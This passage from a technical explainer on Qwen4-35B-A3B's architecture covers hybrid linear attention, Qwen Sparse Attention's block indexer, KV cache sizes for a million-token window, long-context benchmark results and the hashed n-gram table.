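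Zhang and colleagues then trained three models with 48 billion parameters each, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, one was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and one was Kimi Linear. The long-text tests went up to 128,000 tokens.

| | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, short) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
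| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (reasoning over long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (questions that combine several sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Full attention beat Kimi Linear on three of the eight long-text scores in the Kimi Linear paper, although the abstract claims a sizeable lead over full attention "across all evaluated tasks". For Qwen4, the middle column matters most, because Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet and not Moonshot's refinement of it. After pre-training, this hybrid beat full attention on 8 of 14 short benchmarks but came out one point behind on long texts. The gap is small, and Moonshot had an interest in its own design looking better than the older one. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that Gated DeltaNet improves a model's use of long texts, though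 it does reduce the computing resources they require while keeping quality about the same.

Three quarters of the layers have no growing cache, which cuts the total cache size by up to 75%. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 11.48 for full attention. Much of this speed-up comes from using the memory freed by the smaller cache to serve more users at once. For a single user, the speed-up was 2.2 times, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid was about as fast as Kimi Linear.

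Hybrids offer little advantage on short texts. In Moonshot's tests, they processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed as full attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which the advantage begins at about 8,000 tokens.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, used linear attention in large models before Qwen did. Its MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 models mixed full attention with a linear type called Lightning Attention, but the company returned to full attention in every layer for M2, which has 230 billion parameters. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in the post *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025).

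According to the post, the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time and in small-scale experiments. But in bigger models, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several pieces of information. The team developed a proxy measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the team didn't know whether the measure would still be valid for bigger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that the tests hadn't revealed. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computing power, which linear attention is supposed to save.

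The post also lists practical problems with linear attention. It was much more sensitive to numerical precision, which makes it harder to store the state in few bits. Servers often reuse the cache when several requests begin with the same text. With ordinary attention, the cache for the shared text is the first part of a longer cache, but a server can't recover a linear layer's earlier state from a later one, so it has to save copies as it processes the text. Drafting several tokens ahead creates a similar problem. If the main model rejects a draft, an attention layer drops the extra keys and values, while a linear layer has to go back to a saved state.

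VentureBeat later wrote in *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* that such shortcuts had "crippled" multi-hop reasoning. MiniMax's own account is milder, describing a deficit that the team could apparently repair but could no longer measure with confidence. Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, likewise objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had never declared efficient attention dead. MiniMax's post says the company was still working on it.

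Another technical reason not to apply MiniMax's result directly to Qwen4 is that Lightning Attention has neither the delta rule nor a gate that responds to the current token. Yang and colleagues classify it as linear attention whose rate of fading doesn't depend on the text. The tests on small models suggest that both missing features matter, but a better update rule doesn't remove the limit on what a fixed-size state can store. In Moonshot's comparison, both hybrids scored one to four points lower than full attention on LongBench v2 and Frames, the tests in the table that come closest to multi-hop reasoning. If this is the weakness that MiniMax saw, it is now fairly small.

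Developers have since dealt with most of the practical problems. Moonshot released software that runs Kimi Linear in vLLM without changing how vLLM manages caches. Qwen4-35B-A3B comes with a module for drafting tokens. Alibaba charges a separate price for reused input to Qwen4-Max, so its servers can evidently reuse text despite the Gated DeltaNet layers. 박정환 reports that this price is 70% lower than the equivalent price for Qwen3.8-Max.

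Hybrids can work at more than ten times the size of M2, as Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagships and Moonshot's Kimi K3 show. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a larger Kimi Linear, with 69 linear layers and 24 of full attention. To find out whether full attention would have reasoned better at that size, someone would have to train a second model that differs only in its attention layers, as Moonshot did at 48 billion parameters.

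MiniMax gave up full attention again in 2026, when it announced sparse rather than linear attention for M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports speed-ups at a million tokens of 9.7 times for processing a prompt and 15.6 times for writing. Moonshot made a similar change within its hybrid. Raschka notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers but replaces the other 24 with sparse attention, which selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

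Qwen4 also combines linear and sparse layers, so the evidence from earlier hybrids applies less directly to it. In Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter comparison, about every fourth layer could attend to the entire text and make up for what the linear layers had lost. No layer in Qwen4 attends to the entire text, so if its sparse-attention layers fail to select the relevant passage, the model has to rely on what the Gated DeltaNet states retain of it.

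## Qwen Sparse Attention: choosing which earlier text to read

Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) lets Qwen4 look up exact passages of earlier text at any distance. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses it in 10 layers. In each, a small component called the indexer scores the earlier text in blocks of four tokens. The layer keeps the highest-scoring blocks, up to 512, and runs ordinary attention over only their tokens. According to 박정환's summary of Hugging Face's launch post, each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens, plus up to three at the end of the text that don't yet fill a block.

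The formulas come from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, which describes QSA in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That model has the same block size and limit as Qwen4-35B-A3B, so their indexers probably work in much the same way.

### How the indexer chooses

The indexer computes a key of 128 numbers from each token's vector, separate from the keys that attention itself uses. It averages the keys of four consecutive tokens to get a single key for the block, rescales it and rotates it to mark the position of the block's first token. For the token that the model is currently processing, it also computes four queries. The score of block $b$ for token $i$ is:

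$$I_{ib} = \sum_{h=1}^{4} \max(0,\; q_i^h \cdot \bar{k}_b)$$

Here $q_i^h$ is one of the four queries and $\bar{k}_b$ is the block's key. The indexer multiplies each query by the key, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest.

Suppose a text reads "The New York train leaves from platform nine. Coffee costs two dollars. Which platform?" and every word and punctuation mark is one token. The text then has four complete blocks, with the final question mark left over. The next table shows invented results for a simpler indexer with two queries.

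| Block | First query | Second query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York train | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| leaves from platform nine | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| . Coffee costs two | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| dollars . Which platform | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the layer can keep only two blocks, it keeps the first two. It then attends to their eight tokens and the question mark, but not to the text about the price of coffee. Negative results count as zero, so a bad match with one query can't cancel a good match with another.

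The layer uses the averaged keys only to choose the blocks. It then uses the original keys and values of the individual tokens, as the SGLang team's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: Day-0 Support in SGLang* (2026) explains. Attention can therefore still give "nine" a large share and "from" almost none. Each QSA layer makes its own selection, which all its attention heads share.

### Which part of the cost still grows

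A text of up to 2,048 tokens fits within the limit, so QSA selects every token and gives the same result as ordinary attention. As texts grow beyond that length, attention covers a smaller share of their tokens, while the indexer still covers all of them.

| Length of text | Blocks that the indexer scores for the last token | Selected tokens | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 512 | 2,048 | all |
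| 65,536 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 1 in 32 |
| 262,144 | 65,536 | 2,048 | 1 in 128 |
| 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 2,048 | 1 in 512 |

For a text that fills the window, QSA reduces attention's 550 billion comparisons per head to about 2.1 billion, but the indexer has to make about 137 billion comparisons with block keys for each of its queries. Doubling the text's length only doubles the computation for attention but quadruples it for the indexer. QSA therefore makes the quadratic part of the computation much smaller without removing it. The SGLang team notes that beyond a few thousand tokens, the indexer, not attention, determines how much computation the layer needs.

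The same is true of memory traffic when the model generates text. With Flash-Next's dimensions, ordinary attention reads about 1.07 billion stored numbers per layer for each new token at the full million-token length. QSA reads 2.1 million for attention and 33.6 million for the indexer, which is 30 times less in total. QSA doesn't save storage, because it keeps the keys and values it skips, which may be needed for a later token.

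The measured speed-up is smaller than this count suggests. Sorting a quarter of a million scores and collecting scattered tokens also take time. In the Qwen team's tests at a million tokens, QSA was 7.6 times as fast as ordinary attention when processing a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when writing. It became faster than ordinary attention at about 64,000 tokens. These figures are for the attention module alone, so the model as a whole gains less.

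Drafting several tokens ahead would normally require running the indexer for each one. Flash-Next's drafting module reuses one selection for all of them, since moving a few tokens forward in a long text hardly changes which blocks are relevant. This didn't make the drafts worse in tests with four drafting steps, where the model accepted 4.07 tokens per round on average, compared with 4.06 for a version with full attention.

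### How the indexer learns

The indexer either selects a block or doesn't, so a slight change to one of its weights usually leaves the selection unchanged. The error in predicting the next token therefore gives little information about how to adjust that weight. The Qwen team instead trains the indexer to imitate full attention.

The team starts from a model that has full attention in every fourth layer. For each token, they add up the attention shares from all heads to see which parts of the text the layer uses most. They then rate each block by the highest share among its four tokens, because an average would hide single important tokens. For example, a block with shares of 30%, 0%, 0% and 0% contains the token that matters most but has a lower average than a block with four shares of 8%.

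After rescaling, these ratings add up to one, and the indexer learns to match them. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

$$D_i = \sum_b \hat{a}_{ib} \ln \frac{\hat{a}_{ib}}{p_{ib}}$$

Here $\hat{a}_{ib}$ is the rating of block $b$ for token $i$, and $p_{ib}$ is the block's share after a softmax is applied to the indexer's scores. $D_i$ is zero if the ratings and shares are identical. This stage trains only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

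The team then switches on the selection and trains the entire model for another 8,000 steps, on about 200 billion tokens. In experiments with models of the same size as Qwen4-35B-A3B, performance clearly dropped without this second stage, because the rest of the model had not been trained to work with incomplete text. A short period of joint training restored performance to the level of full attention.

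During the second stage, the indexer's training covers only the blocks it selects. This saves a lot of computation, but it probably makes some mistakes hard to correct, because if the indexer fails to select an important block, that block doesn't enter the comparison.

Flash-Next's loss with QSA ended within about 0.0001 of its loss with full attention, a negligible difference. Its average score on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and code rose from 75.9 to 76.8, and only the multilingual score fell, by 0.7 points. The gain shows that the conversion did no noticeable damage to general ability, but it is weak evidence for sparse attention because many questions in such tests fit within the limit of 2,048 tokens.

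### Differences from DeepSeek's designs

QSA follows two designs from DeepSeek. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) appeared in early 2025, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) came later that year in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

| | NSA | DSA | QSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a token attends to | Selected blocks, summaries of all blocks and a window of recent text | Selected tokens | Selected blocks and the unfinished block at the end |
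| Unit of selection | Large blocks, typically 64 tokens | Single tokens | Blocks of four tokens |
| What ranks the text | Attention to the block summaries | A separate indexer | A separate indexer that works on averaged keys |
| How the ranking is trained | Together with the model, from the start | By imitating full attention in an existing model | By imitating full attention in an existing model |

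*QUILT* (2026) notes that NSA showed a model can learn with sparse attention from the start of training. NSA's block summaries also contribute to the layer's output, so ordinary training on text improves the summaries and therefore the ranking. DSA's practical advantage is that a company can add it to a model it has already trained. Raschka's *DeepSeek Sparse Attention* lists GLM-5 and Tencent's Hy4-preview among the models from other developers that use DSA.

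In DeepSeek's tests, NSA beat full attention on most benchmarks, and the first model with DSA scored about the same as its predecessor. DSA saves considerable time, but its indexer still scores every token. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) breaks down the time one layer takes to process a 128,000-token prompt. In DeepSeek-R1, which uses full attention, attention takes 91% of the time. In DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses DSA, the indexer and the selection take 47%, and attention over the selected tokens takes 24%. If the rest of the layer takes the same time in both models, DSA makes the whole layer about three times as fast.

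QSA tries to reduce that 47%. The Qwen team reports that averaging keys speeds up the indexer and the selection by a factor roughly equal to the block size. Cutting the 47% to a quarter of its size would shorten the DeepSeek layer's time by another 35%.

Choosing tokens in blocks of four makes the selection coarser. Raschka points out in *Qwen Sparse Attention* that one relevant token brings its three neighbours with it, whereas DSA can choose each token independently. The neighbours are often useful because they belong to the same phrase, but when they aren't, they take up three quarters of the block. Larger blocks would be less precise and waste more space, but they suit the hardware better because, as NVIDIA notes, graphics processors can then fetch keys in bulk.

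The Qwen team also tested IndexShare, which reduces indexing time by having neighbouring attention layers use the same selection. In models of the 35B-A3B size, QSA with a quarter of the indexing time matched full attention on long texts, while IndexShare did not match it even with half. In a hybrid model, linear layers separate neighbouring attention layers, so the attention layers often need different parts of the text.

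MiniMax chose another compromise. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), its model selects blocks separately for each group of attention heads, whereas in QSA, heads that need different parts of the text have to share one limited selection.

### Finding one sentence

Suppose a million-token archive contains the sentence "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot." and the user asks at the end where the spare key is. If each word and the full stop is one token, the sentence lies in three blocks. QSA can select up to 512 blocks, so these three only need to rank in the top 0.2% of the archive's 262,144. Each of the model's ten QSA layers also makes a new selection for every token of the question and the answer, so a block missed in one selection can be chosen in another.

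The selection may even help attention focus on the sentence once it has been found. If "flowerpot" has an attention score of 10 and all other tokens have a score of 0, the exponential of its score is about 22,000, compared with 1 for each other token. "Flowerpot" then gets only 2% of the attention among 1,048,576 tokens but 91% among 2,048. In practice the advantage is smaller because the other selected tokens also tend to have high scores. Still, this could explain why Flash-Next did slightly better with QSA than with full attention on RULER, a retrieval test, when texts exceeded 512,000 tokens.

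The search becomes unreliable when many passages look alike. If the archive describes the hiding places of thousands of keys in similar words, more than 512 blocks may match the question about equally well, and the right one may not be selected. The search may also miss a sentence whose relevance isn't obvious, because the indexer computed that sentence's key without using the question, and four short queries can't express every connection that attention might have found.

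### Counting every mention of a name

Now suppose the archive mentions Anna 5,000 times and the user asks at the end for the exact number. The mentions are about 210 tokens apart on average, so most lie in different blocks, and a single selection can include only about 512 of them, roughly a tenth. When single tokens are scattered like this, QSA is limited by the number of blocks it can select rather than by the 2,048 tokens they contain. DSA could select four times as many mentions but would still miss more than half.

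Ordinary attention isn't well suited to counting either, because its output is an average, and the average of 5,000 identical values is the same as that of 500. But each token's share of the attention does depend on the number of mentions. If the current token and each mention of Anna have the same attention score, and all other tokens' scores are negligible, the current token gets a share of 1/501 with 500 mentions and 1/5,001 with 5,000. Later layers could in principle work out the count from that share.

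With QSA, this signal stops changing once the selection is full. If the current token is in the unfinished block, which the layer always includes, the token's share is about 1/513 whether the archive mentions Anna 1,000 or 5,000 times, so the layer's output for this token can't be used to tell the two counts apart.

The model as a whole may still be able to count past 512. Tokens at the ends of chapters could each collect the count for their chapter in one layer, and the final token could add up these counts in a later layer. But the model would have to learn this procedure and carry it out exactly for any name. RULER includes questions about the most frequent words in a text, which are closer to counting than retrieval is, but the Qwen team reports only averages across all RULER tasks.

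### What the linear layers can make good

The Gated DeltaNet layers read every token, including those that QSA never selects. They can retain a document's subject and general course of events, which often matter more than exact wording. They also help the indexer, because a token's vector already contains information from earlier text by the time it reaches a QSA layer. A block containing "she resigned in May" can therefore have a key that reflects who "she" is.

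An experiment by the Qwen team suggests that this long memory is useful. The team trained two 25-billion-parameter models with full attention in every fourth layer. The remaining layers used Gated DeltaNet in one model and attention that reached back only 128 tokens in the other. The Gated DeltaNet model averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, and the other averaged 51.2. The largest gap was in mathematics, at 54.0 against 45.5. These benchmarks don't use very long texts, so they are stronger evidence that the linear layers help overall than that they carry information over long distances.

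The linear layers can't reliably recover a passage that the indexer has missed. Their fixed-size memory might retain that the archive mentions a spare key, but later text tends to overwrite details like its hiding place.

The delta rule is poorly suited to counting because it corrects stored values instead of adding to them. If each mention of "Anna" writes the same value under the same key at full strength, the state after 5,000 mentions is the same as after one. A lower writing strength would keep a rough count. With a strength of 0.001 and no fading, the stored value reaches 39% of its maximum after 500 mentions and 99% after 5,000. An even lower strength would delay this saturation but make small differences hard to read.

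Such a tally also has to start before the first mention. If the question comes after the archive, the model would have needed to keep a tally for every name the user might ask about. Putting the question first avoids this, though it doesn't guarantee an exact count. The model can also count chapter by chapter in its written reasoning, since it selects again which earlier text to read for each token it writes. With command-line access, it can use an ordinary search program to count the mentions exactly.

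## The million-token window: what it holds, what it costs and how well it is used

According to launch reports such as TechNode's, Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts up to a million tokens in its context window. The computer running it may have enough memory for far fewer, and the model's answers may become unreliable long before the window is full.

### Native and extended length

The user's input and everything the model writes share the window's 1,048,576 tokens. According to Unsloth, Alibaba suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final answer in agent tasks. Reserving both leaves 655,360 tokens for input. In a long conversation, the model's earlier reasoning also takes up space because the default settings keep it.

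Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts a million tokens natively, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed YaRN to do so. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists the older model's context length as 262,000 tokens, "extendable to 1.01M via YaRN".

Qwen's attention layers mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, and YaRN modifies this rotation. The numbers rotate in pairs, each at its own speed. The product of a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 64 of the 256 numbers in each head rotate, according to *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026), which makes 32 pairs.

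Suppose one slow pair makes a full turn every million tokens, and the longest training texts had 262,144 tokens. During training, the pair's angle then differs by at most 94 degrees between any two tokens. Two tokens that are 500,000 apart differ by 180 degrees, which is outside the range the model was trained on. YaRN turns the pair at a quarter of the speed, which reduces the difference to 45 degrees, within that range. YaRN does not slow fast pairs. A pair that turns once every 20 tokens has already gone through every angle in training, and slowing it by the same factor would cut the difference between neighbouring tokens from 18 degrees to 4.5. YaRN slows the pairs in between by intermediate amounts.

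However, rescaling changes the distances that familiar angles represent. In the slow pair, a distance of 100,000 tokens now gives the angle that 25,000 gave in training. This is why rescaling can worsen results on short texts, and why a native window is better than an extended one of the same size.

The Qwen team also tried removing the rotation, which would leave nothing to rescale. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that this made little difference in pre-training. But after post-training, the version without rotation was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping, so the team kept the rotation.

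A native window doesn't guarantee that a model uses its full length well. How well it does depends on how many of the training texts were that long, and on how often predicting the next token in them required information from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

### What fits in the window

The next table gives rough capacities. The text figures are based on about three quarters of an English word per token and 500 words per page. The image and video figures are based on the assumption that Qwen4-35B-A3B converts pictures to tokens in the same way as other recent Qwen models.

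| Material | Tokens | Amount that fills the window |
|---|---|---|
| Page of English text | about 670 | about 1,570 pages |
| Line of code | about 10 | about 105,000 lines |
| Image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | 2,040 | 514 images |
| Minute of video at 640 × 384 pixels | 14,400 | 73 minutes |

The vision encoder is a small, separate transformer. In recent Qwen models, it cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns the colour values of each patch into a vector. Its layers pass information between the patches, so that the vector for a patch of blue can reflect whether it belongs to the sky or to a shirt. The encoder then merges each square of four patches into one image token, a vector of the length that the language model uses. Each image token therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels and takes up as much room in the window and the cache as a text token.

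For video, the software first picks out frames, typically two per second, and the encoder merges each pair of successive frames. Take a ten-minute recording of a lecture at 640 × 384 pixels:

- At two frames per second, the software keeps 1,200 frames.
- Each frame has 40 × 24 patches, or 960.
- Merging squares of four patches leaves 240 vectors per frame.
- Merging pairs of frames leaves 600 pairs with 240 vectors each, or 144,000 tokens.

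Without the two mergers, the recording would produce 1,152,000 tokens and overflow the window. This count excludes the short time stamps that Qwen's software inserts between frames. The model has no audio input, so it needs a separate transcript of the lecturer's words. Ten minutes of speech is about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, so even after merging, the pictures take 72 times as many tokens as the transcript.

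Longer videos fit at lower resolution. Alibaba recommends 224,000 tokens for hour-long videos in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is 62 tokens per second. With the same sampling and merging, that allows frames of about 340 × 190 pixels. The model could still tell when the lecturer changes slides, but it probably couldn't read most of the slides. At this rate, Qwen4-35B-A3B's window would hold about four and a half hours of video.

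### How much memory a full window takes

Whether a computer can hold a full window depends mainly on the KV cache. Its size in bytes is:

$$\text{cache} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times n \times b$$

The 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. $L$ is the number of attention layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ the size of each head, $n$ the number of tokens and $b$ the number of bytes per stored number. There are fewer key-value heads than query heads because several query heads share the same keys and values.

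Qwen4-35B-A3B has 10 attention layers, according to 박정환's summary of the model card. Its predecessors are the best guide to its key-value heads. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* lists two key-value heads of 256 numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and *GateSight* (2026) also lists two per layer for Flash-Next. If Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same heads, it stores 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 = 10,240 numbers per token, or 20,480 bytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per number.

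The cache for a full window then takes 20,480 × 1,048,576 bytes, or 21.5 GB. The same text in an ordinary file would take about 4 MB, so the cache is about 5,000 times as large.

The fixed-size states of the 30 Gated DeltaNet layers add only about 31 MB at 16 bits, if they have the same dimensions as in earlier Qwen models. The indexer's averaged keys take up another 0.7 GB for a full window.

The table compares this cache with that of a model of the same shape that has ordinary attention in all 40 layers.

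| Length of text | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 10 attention layers | Same shape, 40 attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 262,144 | 5.4 GB | 21.5 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 21.5 GB | 85.9 GB |

The hybrid can hold a million tokens in the memory that the older design needs for a quarter of a million. The dense Qwen models work the same way. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with texts of more than two million tokens, notes that 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B account for most of the storage a long text requires.

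Sharing keys and values saves more memory than Gated DeltaNet does. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 16 query heads in each attention layer. If each head had its own keys and values, as in the original transformer, and all 40 layers used attention, a full window would need 687 GB. Using two key-value heads instead of 16 reduces this by a factor of eight, and replacing three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet reduces it by another factor of four.

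### Making the cache smaller

Qwen Sparse Attention doesn't add to these savings, because it keeps the whole cache and only reduces how much of it the processor reads for each new token.

Saving storage requires making the cache itself smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one approach, in which some attention layers merge the keys and values of several successive tokens into a single entry and then select among the merged entries, while others compress the text much more heavily. If Qwen4 merged its keys and values in fours, its full cache would shrink from 21.5 GB to 5.4 GB. But attention could no longer distinguish the four tokens in an entry, which it can do with QSA. DeepSeek-V4 keeps a small window of recent entries alongside the compressed ones to preserve local detail.

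Another way is to delete entries that are unlikely to matter. *GateSight* uses the memory of the linear layers to predict, before the question is known, which entries attention will need. If the prediction is wrong, the deleted entries can't be recovered.

The simplest way is to use fewer bits per number. At 8 bits, a full window takes 10.7 GB, at some risk to accuracy.

Many users will have far less than the full window. 박정환 describes a setup on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory that limits the cache to 32,768 tokens, 1/32 of the model's maximum. On a server, each conversation needs its own cache unless it shares its opening text with others. Three full windows with no text in common need about 64 GB, nearly as much as the main model's weights at 16 bits. People who rent the model don't have to provide this memory themselves. 박정환 reports that Alibaba's own service charges $0.06 per million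 input tokens, so sending a full window costs about six cents each time, before any discount for reuse.

### What long-text tests measure

The oldest common test hides one sentence, such as "The spare key is under the flowerpot," in a long, unrelated text and asks where the spare key is. A model can often pass this "needle" test by matching words, because the question and the hidden sentence both contain "spare key".

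RULER, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2024, adds harder tasks. Some hide several needles or surround the right one with similar ones. Others require the model to follow a chain of assignments (X is 5, Y equals X, Z equals Y), find the most frequent words, or answer questions about real passages mixed with irrelevant ones. The final score is the average of all these tasks.

OpenAI's MRCR tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. The text is a long invented conversation in which the user repeats certain requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce, say, the third of these poems. In the eight-needle version, eight answers fit the description, so the model has to keep track of their order as well as find them. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right answer, and a model that reproduced one of the eight at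 random would get 12.5% from correct guesses alone.

Reasoning tests such as LongBench v2 contain questions whose answers aren't stated in the text, so the model has to combine or interpret passages. These tests are the closest to real work, but their results are the hardest to explain, because a wrong answer may come from a missed passage or a mistake in reasoning.

Even simple recall becomes difficult when a task requires finding many items. If a model has a 99% chance of finding each item, independently of the others, it will find all of them 92% of the time when there are eight, but only 37% of the time when there are 100. A lawyer who wants every clause on liability in a large archive therefore needs a far more accurate model than a lawyer who wants a single clause.

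### Results up to a million tokens

The closest detailed evidence on Qwen4-35B-A3B comes from tests of another model, Flash-Next. The Qwen team compared QSA with full attention in the same layers of that model, using RULER and the eight-needle version of MRCR.

| Test and length | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
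| RULER, 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

The Qwen team emphasises that QSA did better than full attention on the longest texts, but the more important result is that both versions' scores fell sharply on MRCR. With QSA, the score dropped from 93 to 41 between 256K and 512K tokens, and at a million tokens it was only about twice what picking at random would give. This drop is hard to see in the average over both tests, 80.93 for QSA, because RULER scores hardly declined.

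The two tests also produce very different estimates of how long a text Flash-Next can use. RULER counts a length as effective if the model scores above 85.6%, which is what Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, scored on texts of 4,000 tokens. Flash-Next passes that threshold in every range up to a million tokens, although the last figure is an average for 512K to 1M and the score at the far end may be lower. On MRCR, it stops being reliable somewhere between 256K and 512K.

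Sparse selection can't explain the collapse, because the version with full attention fell even further. A more likely cause is the length of the training texts. The Qwen team trained QSA on sequences of 256K tokens, also Flash-Next's native length, and the MRCR score collapses somewhere beyond that. At distances longer than those in training, a model seems able to find a distinctive needle fairly well but not to keep eight similar passages in order.

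If this explanation is right, Qwen4-35B-A3B should do much better than Flash-Next between 256K and a million tokens, since its native window covers the entire range. But it also has half the active parameters, and it's impossible to tell how much that matters from Flash-Next's MRCR scores or from the Qwen team's trial models of the 35B-A3B size. The team tested the trial models' long-text performance on RULER, which Flash-Next handled with little trouble anyway.

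QSA outscored full attention on MRCR only at lengths for which neither version was trained. At 128K and 256K, within Flash-Next's native window, it scored 1.2 points lower. For a model with a native window of a million tokens, that small deficit may be a better indication of how QSA compares with full attention.

### Decline within the window

Models can also get worse long before they reach their limit. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *NoLiMa*, a needle test that avoids shared words between the question and the hidden sentence. The hidden sentence might place a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. All the models accepted at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 most fell below half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%.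 Such questions could be especially hard for QSA, since its indexer may miss a passage whose relevance isn't obvious.

Models can do worse on long inputs even when they miss no relevant passages. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, coding and questions about texts. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could recite all the relevant information. It still fell when the researchers masked every irrelevant token so that the models could attend only to the relevant ones. An indexer that always chose the right blocks would have much the same effect as this mask, so perfect selection alone wouldn't make a long text as easy as a short one.

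Both studies tested older models, so their percentages are weak evidence about Qwen4. Flash-Next's near-perfect RULER scores up to 256K show how much retrieval has improved. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, which can depend on consulting many places at once. *LOCKS* (2026), a paper on another method for selecting parts of the cache, reports a test of Flash-Next on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, with a limit on how many tokens QSA could select. Flash-Next solved 66.7% of the problems with a limit of 64 tokens and 86.7% with a limit of 512. On easier problems from another test, the limit made no clear difference. The problems were short, so most of the text to select from was the model's own reasoning. The set was also small, and the model attempted each problem only once.

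Du and colleagues found a partial remedy that requires no change to the model. They prompted it to copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the copy, which turns a long task into a short one, provided the model finds the evidence. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, this would gather scattered passages into a few neighbouring blocks, where both the indexer and the linear layers can handle them more easily.

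## The n-gram table: knowledge kept outside the main model

More than a third of the parameters that Qwen4-35B-A3B learned in training are in its n-gram table. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The model looks up the last two or three tokens in the table and adds the result to its own vectors in its second layer.

### Looking up "New York City"

Suppose each word is one token and the model has reached "City". The last two tokens are "York City" and the last three are "New York City". As Kellogg explains, the software hashes each sequence eight ways, which gives sixteen row numbers. It fetches these rows, each with 128 numbers, and joins them into one vector of 2,048 numbers.

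A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any input into a number within a given range. For example, a toy table might have 13 rows, numbered 0 to 12, and "New", "York" and "City" might have the vocabulary numbers 5, 8 and 3. One hash function multiplies these by 2, 3 and 7, adds the results to get 55 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 13, which is 3. A second function multiplies them by 4, 1 and 6 instead, which gives a sum of 46 and a remainder of 7. "New York City" therefore always leads to rows 3 and 7. Training adjusts the numbers in these rows whenever a sequence that leads to them occurs in the training text, but it doesn't change which rows a sequence leads to.

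The table has 20.5 billion parameters, in about 160 million rows of 128 numbers each. It takes up 41 GB at 16 bits per number, and the lookup for one token reads 4,096 bytes.

The predecessor's table has more rows and more numbers per row. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives its exact size as 320,001,536 rows of 160 numbers.

### Collisions and gates

With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, there are about 62 billion possible pairs and 15 quadrillion possible triples. Most never occur in real text, but those that do still far outnumber the table's rows, so different sequences have to share rows. In the toy table, the first hash function also assigns row 3 to another phrase, say "a glass of", whose vocabulary numbers are 6, 2 and 9. Both phrases then update row 3 during training, sometimes in conflicting ways, and the more frequent phrase has more influence on it.

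This is why the model uses several hash functions. The second one sends "a glass of" to row 2 instead of row 7, so the two phrases share one row but not both. If each of Qwen4's sixteen functions has its own sixteenth of the table, each has 10 million rows available, and two given triples have practically no chance of sharing all eight of their rows.

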